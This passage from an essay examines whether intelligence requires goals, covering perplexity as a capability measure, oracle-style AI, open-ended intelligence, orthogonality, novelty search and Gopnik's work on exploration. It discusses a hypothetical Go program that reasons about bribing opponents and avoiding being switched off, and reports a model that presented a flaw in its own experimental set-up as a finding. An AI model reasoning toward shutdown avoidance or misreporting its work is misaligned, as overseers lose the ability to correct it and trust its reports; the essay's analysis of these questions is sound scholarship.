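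Prediction on this measure is equivalent to compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a word's surprisal is also the minimum number of bits needed to store it so that anyone with the same predictor can recover it. A program that has captured the regularities in a text therefore needs fewer bits to store it. Program A could in principle store the four words in 6 bits, while Program B would need about 10.5. For long texts, practical methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum.

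Neither program has to care about the poem, because the examiner sets accuracy as the goal of the test and the score is the same whether or not the program has any goal. Developers also use log loss to adjust a language model during pretraining, so an observer might think the model has the goal of predicting well. But a system with that goal might be expected to act on it, for example by steering people towards more predictable text, and a model that only outputs probabilities for a fixed text does not.

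The examiner also has to choose which text to use, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose how much weight to give each environment. Log loss doesn't depend on how much a word matters, so a program might improve its score more by learning a scribe's spelling habits than by working out who wrote the poem. The schoolteacher would call that a poor use of effort, but only because she wants a particular question answered.

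### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and setting shared safety standards. He also published the log-perplexity (also called log loss) of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training for this purpose. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The better predictors were also better at mathematics, as we would expect if intelligence is the ability to model the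 world.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on AI development on pretraining loss, which are listed in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test. And a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

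Kaplan supports the first of these with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores below o1 and o3. Three Anthropic models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its abilities but no maximum.

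Other evidence suggests that prediction is a large part of what makes these models capable, but not all of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, although almost three years separate them. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. This counts against perplexity on Carnap's test of fruitfulness, at least for now,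 because a fruitful measure should support laws that predict what comes next.

These results seem to favour Byrnes over Hawkins. When developers rewarded models for solving problems, the models became much better at it, with almost no change in the pretraining score. That is roughly what we would expect from Byrnes's argument about habits of thought. The improvement doesn't show that o3 has goals, because training with rewards can produce useful habits in a system without any.

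Defenders of Hawkins can reply that reinforcement learning didn't make o3 more intelligent than GPT-4o, and only made better use of similar intelligence, as Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests. This is consistent, but it means that a model can solve many more problems without being more intelligent, which fits poorly with how people use the word. Alternatively, they can say that pretraining loss is too narrow a measure of prediction. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text immediately, before the later training. A model that works through a problem step by step may predict the answer far better, but the loss wouldn't include that improvement. I find this second reply more convincing, though it gives up the main attraction of perplexity, a single number for predictive ability.

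### Prediction and benefit

Joseph Chen finds a similar gap between predicting and making use of predictions. He compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Prediction does best on Carnap's tests because it explains a great deal and researchers can measure it in practice. Log loss makes this plausible because it is exact and applies in the same way to a person and a machine, provided that both state probabilities. It also avoids words such as "broad", "deep" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they like.

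Chen thinks a definition based purely on prediction fails to explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit. If two sailors both foresee a storm and only one stays in harbour, such a definition ranks them equally. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with "gainability", the ability to benefit from those predictions. He also distinguishes spontaneous from reactive predictions, and uses these ideas together to explain creativity, learning and planning. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 fit this two-part definition quite well, if we take pretraining loss as a measure of prediction and suppose that reinforcement learning mostly raised gainability.

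But "benefit" needs a standard, which could bring goals back into the definition. If the standard is what the system itself wants, only a system with goals of its own can be intelligent, and Hawkins's machine without motives is not. If an examiner sets the standard, gainability means meeting the test's goals, and the definition moves much closer to Legg and Hutter's, with prediction as an added requirement.

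A third reading suits Hawkins better. Since a system can have an ability without using it, a system could have gainability if it would use its predictions to advantage once given a goal, even if it has none now. On this reading, a system doesn't need to have a goal to be intelligent, although explaining gainability still requires mentioning goals. Similarly, Hawkins's map has no destination, but it is a good map because it would help people reach the places they might want to go.

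The schoolteacher is a harder case for the hypothesis. She correctly predicts which archive holds the next clue, but the knowledge she gains there has almost no other use. If knowledge is a benefit in itself, she benefits a good deal, but then a pure predictor would also benefit just by learning, and gainability would add little. If knowledge is a benefit only because she wants it, the standard for what counts as a benefit comes from a goal she holds.

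### An oracle that answers only when asked

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that a system can be generally intelligent without goals of its own. Their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026), argues that current language models are already generally intelligent. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They also hold that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, which is close to Hawkins's idea.

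*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, quotes writers who reply to the objection that language models lack agency. They accept that the models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted. Even coding agents, which can draft features and fix bugs by themselves, typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they think that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that humans having both autonomy and intelligence doesn't make one a condition of the other.

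The oracle can meet the goals set in a test without having goals of its own, like a reference program that sits idle between questions. This comparison is a good argument against the view that every kind of intelligence requires having a goal.

Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the commentary moves too quickly. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between subjects, form new goals in response to new situations, and pursue them adaptively. He claims only that this view is plausible and that the oracle comparison doesn't answer it. He adds that the examples elsewhere in the commentary show at most that a system is intelligent, when the question is whether it is generally intelligent. That objection could also apply to the oracle example.

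Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out a tension that strengthens Conner's objection. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require a body, although some of the things humans do involve moving. A similar tension applies to goals. Deciding which question deserves twenty years of work seems to be a cognitive task that people do. If so, an oracle that never chooses a question falls short on that task by Chen and colleagues' own definition. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, or that an oracle could identify which questions are worth asking if asked to. The second answer is fairly strong because it separates judging that a question is worthwhile from being moved to pursue it, and only the judgement is obviously a matter of intelligence.

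The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by results. He says a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter had considered such a table and were willing to accept it, so they disagree with Maudlin about the concept of intelligence. His objection also applies to the oracle, since accurate answers alone don't show whether a system has a model of the world. Hawkins can agree with Maudlin, because his own definition requires a learned model and a table that someone filled in beforehand hasn't learned anything.

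Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also distinguish a correct output from the process that produced it. In one comparison they describe, language models often matched people's verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. They argue that the original standards for artificial general intelligence included "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and that language models lack persistent goals.

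Their appeal to the original standards is weaker than it looks, because the formula in one definition they cite, Legg and Hutter's, doesn't require an agent to hold any goal. Persistence affects the score, since a system that lost track of its task halfway through would do badly in many environments, but an examiner can supply the task. Their comments on mathematics are also out of date. They described AI's successes there as correct proofs for isolated open problems that reflected rapid recombination of existing techniques, but by November Pachocki was reporting groundbreaking results. That progress weakens their case about competence but doesn't settle Conner's question, because a system can solve a problem someone else chose without being able to form a new goal of its own.

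## Intelligence as the source of new goals

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) presents a more radical version of Will Conner's suggestion that general intelligence includes forming new goals. Definitions like Legg and Hutter's assume an agent, an environment and a goal, then measure how well the agent does. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that these definitions leave out the earlier process by which agents and their goals come to exist. They think this process is itself intelligent, and more general than skill at reaching a goal. They call it open-ended intelligence and offer it as a complement to the goal-based definition.

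Before the schoolteacher could look for the poem's author, for example, she had to notice that nobody knew who it was and decide that it was worth finding out. A score based on goals can only measure what she does after she has settled on her question.

### Why a given goal is a limit

Weinbaum and Veitas start from the idea that setting a goal means setting a problem to solve. An agent with fixed goals can therefore work only on a fixed set of problems, so it can hardly have the most general kind of intelligence. Giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others would not remove this limit, because whatever it did to achieve some of those goals would work against the rest. It could not, for example, both flood a valley and keep it dry. An agent needs a particular perspective from which some outcomes are better than others. That perspective may develop gradually, and they think its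 development involves a kind of intelligence that the usual definition overlooks.

The step about a universal goal is the weakest in the argument. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results across separate environments, as a decathlon adds up an athlete's scores across separate events. It doesn't require the agent to pursue every goal at once, so an agent can be very general without having a universal goal. The rest of the argument still holds, because each environment has a fixed rule for giving rewards, and adding more environments doesn't measure how an agent might develop its own goals.

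A process can produce new goals without being intelligent. A blow to the head, for example, can change what a person wants. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore need to explain what makes some ways of forming goals intelligent.

### How agents and goals take shape

Weinbaum and Veitas's explanation draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied "individuation", the process by which a distinct individual comes into being. One of their examples is an argument between two people who have to act together. What each person says affects what the other says next, and either may change her mind, or the quarrel may get worse. If they agree, they may end up with a shared position that neither held at the start and that nobody could have worked out in advance from general principles.

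Weinbaum and Veitas apply the same idea to any population of things that affect each other, such as cells, people or companies. Some members happen to interact more with each other than with the rest, which creates a faint boundary around them. If those interactions make further ones more likely, the boundary becomes sharper. In a crowd where people speak different languages, for example, they soon spend most of their time with those they can understand. The activities inside a group may eventually sustain each other, as they do in a living cell, and the group then has an identity that it can preserve or lose.

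Values develop along with the group. In a large market, sellers may begin by charging very different prices for the same goods. As buyers and sellers exchange information, the differences shrink. Weinbaum and Veitas think values generally begin like this, unstable and conflicting, and later settle enough to guide behaviour. They describe values as "consolidated goals".

This puts them at odds with the enactive school of cognitive science, from which they borrow a good deal. Its members hold that a living thing's basic value is preserving its own identity. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that the process begins before there is any identity to preserve, and that it can break identities up as well as maintain them. Most individuals, they say, have "fluid identities", which change little from day to day but may change completely over a long time. After twenty years, the schoolteacher may care about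 questions of dialect that she had never heard of when she started. She didn't plan this change, which came about as she read, wrote to other scholars and found things she wasn't looking for.

Their main example is natural evolution. Every organism has solved problems that nobody stated beforehand and that we can identify only from the solutions. Weinbaum and Veitas say that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They also attribute a limited intelligence to rivers, stars, buildings and wars, because these too are individuals that took shape. This is far from ordinary usage, and it weakens their answer to the blow-to-the-head example. If a river has some intelligence because of how it formed, it is hard to see which ways of forming a goal would have none.

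### What the account measures and predicts

Weinbaum and Veitas propose to measure open-ended intelligence by combining two quantities. Integration is the extent to which the states of a population's members depend on each other:

I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula adds up the uncertainty about each member, pᵢ, and subtracts the uncertainty about the whole population, P.

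They describe operational complexity, the other quantity, as the number of distinct behaviours the population can show. To calculate it, they divide the population into two parts and measure how many bits of information one part's state gives about the other's. They average this measure over all divisions in which the smaller part has one member, do the same for two members, and so on up to half the population, then add up the averages.

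Suppose four people each hold up a red or a green card, and each person shows either colour half the time.

| | Integration (bits) | Operational complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose independently | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, with the members of each pair always matching | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four always match | 3 | 2 |

In the middle row, each person's card has 1 bit of entropy, so the four cards have 4 bits when counted separately. The group as a whole has only 2 bits, because one card in each pair determines the other, so integration is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. For operational complexity, any one person's card gives 1 bit of information about the other three. If the group is divided into two halves, the halves share 0 bits when the pairs stay together and 2 bits when they are split up. Two of the three possible divisions split the pairs, so the average is 1.33 bits, and operational complexity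 is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 bits.

These figures conflict with Weinbaum and Veitas's description of their measure. They say a population of independent agents has the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives it a score of zero, because independent agents provide no information about each other. The formula suits their purpose better than the description, since it gives the highest value to the group that is coordinated but still varied. But they never say how to combine the two quantities, so nobody can calculate an overall score. Four lamps wired together in pairs would also get the same figures as the four people.

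Weinbaum and Veitas admit several of these difficulties. The figures don't account for what signals mean to those who exchange them, and don't show whether influence is mutual. They aren't sure that individuation can be quantified at all.

The account also predicts little. They expect interactions that help coordination to become more frequent, and they think intelligence grows mostly in systems between order and disorder. These expectations are too vague to test until someone specifies how much order is too much. They also think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to foresee what purpose a system will serve while it is still forming. They suggest building a simulation to learn more, which would at least require them to choose definite rules.

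### Hume and Kant on judging ends

Whether an intelligent being can judge its goals is a separate question from where those goals come from. David Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". He thought reason can discover facts and work out how to get what we want, but can't by itself give us something to want. Immanuel Kant thought reason can also judge goals and move us to act on its judgement. One of his examples is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a false promise to repay. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't consistently want everyone to follow his policy. Kant concluded that reason forbids the false promise, whatever the man wants.

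A definition of intelligence can reasonably treat final goals as given if Hume is right that choosing them lies outside intelligence. But if Kant is right, an agent that never asks whether its goals are worth pursuing lacks an important part of reason.

Hume's view leaves more room for changing goals than it may seem to. Suppose the schoolteacher learns that her medieval poem is a Victorian forgery. She will probably lose interest, and Hume can say that she reasoned well, because her desire depended on a false belief. Or she may realise that the search leaves her no time for her grandchildren, whom she cares about more. In both cases, she changes one of her goals by reasoning from other things she wants, and followers of Hume can count that reasoning as intelligent.

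The difficult case is someone who decides that a lifelong ambition was worthless and gives it up for that reason, though he still feels drawn to it. Kant's followers can accept his explanation as stated. Hume's followers have to say that he wanted something else more, perhaps a life he could respect. That may be true, but they could invent a suitable desire for any decision, so they need independent evidence that he had this one.

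### Reflecting on a goal and changing it

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) draws a similar distinction between two meanings of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence, as the paper uses the term, includes the ability to reflect on goals and perhaps revise them.

Müller and Cannon use this distinction to criticise a common argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept this for instrumental intelligence. But the argument also assumes that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, which they think is plausible only if the machine has general intelligence. They see no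 reason to assume that such a machine couldn't question its goals.

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. This is a good example of choosing between problems, but the general's final goal stays the same, and she would be a better example if she asked whether the war was worth fighting.

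Müller and Cannon give another, stronger example. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which realises that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it can't win if someone switches it off. They ask why a program that can think so far beyond the board couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose its thinking would stop just before that idea.

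But a system can consider an idea without adopting it as a goal. The program might understand why people think other things are more important and still choose its actions by how likely they are to lead to a win. To decide whether to keep this goal, it needs some standard. If winning is its only standard, it will conclude that giving up the goal would lead to fewer wins, so it can reflect on the goal indefinitely without changing it.

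Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that intelligent beings can revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible intelligent being would not. People also have many competing desires, so they can nearly always judge one goal by the standard of another, which an agent with a single final goal couldn't do.

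Müller and Cannon also consider the view that no goal is really better than any other, and the possibility that a machine knows what is right without being motivated to do it. They don't rule out either, but say that anyone who relies on either has to argue for it.

As with the oracle's questions, judging a goal worthwhile is separate from being motivated to pursue it. So the ability to assess goals could be part of general intelligence, even though it doesn't guarantee good goals.

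### Searching for novelty instead of the exit

Experiments on novelty search give a different reason to be wary of fixed goals: aiming directly at a goal can be a bad way to reach it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. You have to push them together first, which seems to make matters worse.

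Lehman and Stanley used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that each steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense how far away the walls were in six directions and roughly where the exit was. The maze had dead ends that led close to the exit. In each round, the program selected the networks with the best scores and made new ones from them with some changes.

In one version of the experiment, a network's score depended on how close its robot finished to the exit. In another, it depended only on novelty, meaning how far the robot finished from the places where other robots had finished. Lehman and Stanley calculated novelty as the average difference between a robot and its nearest neighbours:

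ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, the μᵢ are the k most similar behaviours among current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures how different two behaviours are. In the maze, dist was the square of the distance between finishing points. If k were 2, a robot that finished 3 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours would score (9 + 25)/2, or 17, while one that finished 1 and 2 units away would score 2.5. A third version of the experiment selected networks at random as a control. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes.

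| | Closeness to exit | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, successful runs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested before success | 56,334 | 18,274 | not given |
| Hard maze, successful runs | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Selecting for closeness to the exit eliminated robots that had started to do this, and did no better than selecting at random. Selecting for novelty kept them because they had reached new places. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, and novelty search produced ones that walked significantly further. At first, a robot could score well by falling over in a new way, but once there were no new ways to fall, only robots that stayed upright could score well.

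One limitation is that the designers decide what counts as new. In the maze, they compared robots by where they finished, which also determines whether a robot has escaped. When they instead compared robots by their final distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. The measure didn't have to be precise, though. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as alike, the search was about three times slower but still worked far better than selecting for closeness to the exit.

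Novelty search also needs a confined space. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could keep finding new places to go in the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and selection for closeness in 2 of 100, which isn't a significant difference. The schoolteacher is in a similar position, because the supply of unread manuscripts is endless and most of them have nothing to do with her poem. She needs some sense of which new things are likely to matter.

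The experiments don't show goals being formed. The robots didn't choose what the experiment rewarded, and Lehman and Stanley still checked whether each one had reached the exit, to know when to stop. The result is consistent with Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives an agent full credit for reaching a goal by an indirect route. The experiments are evidence against always using a goal to guide the search, but not against using one to judge success. But they suggest why an intelligent system might benefit from exploring things with no obvious connection to its task.

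Lehman and Stanley also mention a dispute in biology that affects Weinbaum and Veitas's main example. Some biologists think life became more complex largely as a by-product of random variation, and that natural selection sometimes held complexity back. If they are right, the evolution of complex organisms is less clearly a case of intelligent problem-solving.

### Finding problems and solving them

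Weinbaum and Veitas's claim that general intelligence starts with identifying problems suggests that finding a problem takes a different ability from solving one. A person solving a problem usually knows roughly what a solution would look like, while a person finding one has to notice something others have missed, judge whether it is worth pursuing, and turn it into a question that someone can investigate. For example, a schoolteacher might be the first of thousands of readers to notice that a poem's dialect doesn't fit its supposed date, yet be unable to explain the mismatch.

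Finding a good question is also a problem to solve. An examiner could ask for a research question and mark the answer, and Legg and Hutter could include environments that reward good questions. But the examiner has to recognise a good question, and its value may not become clear for years. So finding a question differs from solving a given problem partly in how much anyone can say beforehand about what counts as success.

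If the abilities are distinct, some systems should be much better at solving problems than at finding them. Recent AI models seem to fit this pattern. They have produced groundbreaking mathematics but do less well on research tasks that leave more to their judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

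Benchmark scores did not predict these results well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the employee standard on average, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. This suggests the work requires abilities that benchmarks largely don't measure. Problem finding could be one of them, but so could gathering context, using tools and presenting results clearly, which the tasks also require.

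In an earlier round of the same project, however, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models could generate promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If finding a problem only means suggesting a direction, it was the easier part. The models did worse at judging what they had found. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, where a good researcher would have recognised a flaw in the set-up.

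Models can also lack new ideas when someone else has chosen the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Because the models had a clear goal, their failure was in finding an original solution. The reuse of old ideas in Hong's test may have the same cause.

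The results support a distinction between carrying out a well-defined task and deciding what is worth doing or reporting. They give less support to the stronger claim that general intelligence requires a system to form its own goals. Epoch's staff chose the tasks, so the tests measured the models' judgement, not whether they would start an investigation on their own. A junior researcher with plenty of her own goals could also make all the same mistakes.

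## Whether curiosity is a separate kind of intelligence

Alison Gopnik's work suggests one reason why a person or a machine might do well on set problems but badly at finding new ones. She thinks that finding out how the world works and using what you already know to get results are different kinds of intelligence, and that more of one tends to mean less of the other. According to the announcement of her Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission Versus Truth* (2025), she concludes that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", artificial or natural.

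### Exploration, exploitation and care

Exploration means acting to learn what is there, and exploitation means acting to gain from what you already know. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, illustrates the difference with the choice of one restaurant for tonight. At your old favourite, you will have a good meal but learn nothing. A new place may be better or worse, but you will learn something by going.

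Gopnik also counts care as a kind of intelligence. In the interview *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she tells the physicist Sean Carroll how hard it is for a parent, teacher or therapist to help someone become independent. The carer has to let the other person try things without letting them come to harm. Care also includes passing on a culture's songs, stories and practical knowledge, which she thinks grandparents do more than parents.

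Each kind of intelligence dominates at a different age. Children explore, adults gather resources, and older people look after the young and pass on what they know. Gopnik allows for exceptions, such as scientists, who go on sabbaticals and to workshops partly to recover a more childlike openness. Her kinds of intelligence include motives as well as skills. Young animals, for example, are both good at learning about new surroundings and eager to do it.

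She is arguing against the idea of a single quantity that people have more or less of, which is a narrower claim than it sounds. Someone who was fairly good at exploring, exploiting and caring would still have general intelligence in the sense of competence across many kinds of problem. The trade-offs would only prevent anyone from being as good as possible at all three at once. Her objection applies better to Legg and Hutter's formula, because it reduces each agent to one number. They could answer that this number is an average, which can hide many trade-offs.

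Gopnik's argument begins with life history, a species' typical pattern of growth, reproduction and ageing. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while human children in foraging societies take at least fifteen years. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20% in an adult. Other people have to provide this food, and Gopnik asks what benefit makes that worthwhile.

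Gopnik's answer draws on a pattern across many birds, mammals and even insects. Species that mature slowly and receive a lot of parental care tend to have relatively large brains and to depend heavily on learning. Crows may need looking after for a year or two, while chickens mature within weeks and are good at little besides pecking for grain. Gopnik infers that childhood is a protected period in which the young can explore without having to support themselves.

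Gopnik acknowledges that the pattern has other possible explanations. A large brain may take a long time to grow, or children may need the years to learn hunting and other skills from adults. There are also exceptions, such as octopuses, which are clever but have no long childhood. To show that her explanation is the best one, Gopnik needs evidence that children think differently from adults and sometimes do better.

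### Childhood as simulated annealing

Gopnik describes the difference by comparing childhood to simulated annealing, a method programmers use to search for good solutions. The name comes from metalworking, where heating and then cooling a metal makes it more robust.

Imagine looking for the highest point in hilly country in thick fog. If you only ever step uphill, you will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one stands across the valley. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes going downhill. In the standard version, the program accepts any step that improves matters. It accepts a step that makes matters worse by an amount d with probability:

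e^(−d/T)

T is called the temperature. If d is 1, the program takes the downhill step 61% of the time when T is 2, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. The program starts with a high temperature, so it searches widely, and then lowers the temperature until it settles at a good point.

On this comparison, a young child searches at a high temperature. In the talk *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik (2019) argued that children's noisiness and impulsiveness look like faults but help them search widely. Adults can plan, resist impulses and concentrate, which helps them act effectively but narrows what they are likely to discover. The brain changes in a similar direction, forming many connections early in life, then strengthening the ones it uses and losing many of the others.

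Other speakers at the event questioned the comparison. The political scientist Robert Axelrod said that annealing programs typically raise the temperature again from time to time, and asked whether something similar happens in adolescence. Gopnik replied that it depends on the problem. In her studies, flexibility in thinking about how machines work falls in adolescence, while flexibility in thinking about why people behave as they do peaks. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, objected that simulated annealing makes poor use of local clues about which direction is uphill. He described newer methods that begin by sampling widely and gradually shift to careful hill-climbing.

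Gopnik agreed that nobody has a general theory of how fast a search should cool. We therefore can't use the comparison to work out how long childhood should last, or which problems should still seem open to a ten-year-old. It explains why searching widely might be useful early on, but experiments are needed to find out whether children really do search more widely.

### Where children learn more than adults

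Adults do better than children on almost all laboratory tasks. Gopnik thinks this is partly because experimenters nearly always set a goal, which favours people who are good at reaching goals. Her evidence comes from the few tasks on which adults don't do better.

Several of them use a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. An experimenter secretly controls it, often with a button under the table. In one study, some participants saw that single blocks could set off the box, and others saw that it took a combination of blocks. Everyone then saw new blocks produce results that fitted either rule, and had to set off the box themselves. Children and adults did equally well when the earlier evidence had favoured single blocks, but children were substantially better at choosing the right blocks when it had favoured combinations. Gopnik's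 group found the same pattern with low-income children and adults in Peru.

Children may still reason in the same way as adults. Both groups thought at first that the combination rule was less likely, but adults, who have seen far more light switches and doorbells, may have been more confident of this. Suppose the evidence favours the combination rule by 4 to 1. A child who began with odds of 2 to 1 against it should end up at 2 to 1 in favour. By the same rule of inference, an adult who began at 20 to 1 against should still be at 5 to 1 against. Gopnik herself says that general assumptions become harder to overturn as experience confirms them.

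Adults also do better when they can run their own tests. Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, notes that most studies showing adults' difficulty with combinations had them watch passively and gave them limited evidence. When adults could choose which objects to try on a modified detector, they reasoned substantially better about combinations, although they still needed more tests than for single causes. The study included no children, so we can't say whether the gap between adults and children would have closed, but at least some of the adults' weakness came from the evidence they had.

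In another of Gopnik's experiments, participants explained why people behaved as they did. They might see Mary and Josie both play happily on a trampoline and both avoid a diving board, which suggests that the trampoline is safe and the diving board isn't. Or they might see Mary approach both and Josie avoid both, which suggests that Mary is brave. Preschoolers gave whichever explanation fitted what they had seen. Six-year-olds and adults tended to talk about bravery even when the evidence pointed to the trampoline. Here too, the older participants, including the six-year-olds, may have had stronger expectations.

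In the experiment that bears most directly on curiosity, participants chose which blocks to put on a machine, knowing that some would earn rewards and others would bring penalties, but not which. The outcome depended on a combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks brought penalties, while black spotted blocks and white striped blocks earned rewards. After one bad result, adults quickly assumed that a single feature, such as being black, was responsible and avoided every block that had it, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks, which brought penalties but let them learn the rule.

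Suppose, for illustration, that there are four kinds of block. Three kinds earn 1 point each, and the black striped kind loses 2.

| Strategy | Points from each round of four blocks |
|---|---|
| Try every block | 1 |
| Avoid all black blocks | 2 |
| Avoid only black striped blocks | 3 |

The child who tries everything earns less than the cautious adult while she keeps doing so, but only she can move to the bottom row. She loses a point in one round of exploring and can win it back in the next.

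The result shows a difference in what children and adults were willing to do. It is weaker evidence of a difference in ability, because the adults never had the information the children had. An adult told to try every block might well have worked out the rule too.

### Playing Crafter with no stated objective

These experiments all gave people a goal, such as making a machine go. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), including Gopnik, tried to observe exploration without an assigned goal. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players wander over a grid, find food and water, fight monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, and needs the pickaxe to mine coal. Nobody told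 the players any of this, and the screen showed no score.

The children still took more than 1,300 actions each on average, and the adults more than 2,700. Lidayan and colleagues measured progress by counting achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and by how much of the map each player visited. They also used reinforcement learning to train computer programs on the same game. They rewarded one group of programs for reaching varied situations, another for reaching unfamiliar ones, and a third for the achievements themselves. A fourth group acted at random.

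Adults explored furthest, beating the children on every measure except breadth, which measured how completely a player had covered the easier achievements before missing one. Adults also beat both groups of programs that earned rewards only for variety or novelty, although each program had a million turns to practise. The programs rewarded for novelty did about as well as the children but covered less of the map. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the programs, which began with no experience, while most of the people had played video games before.

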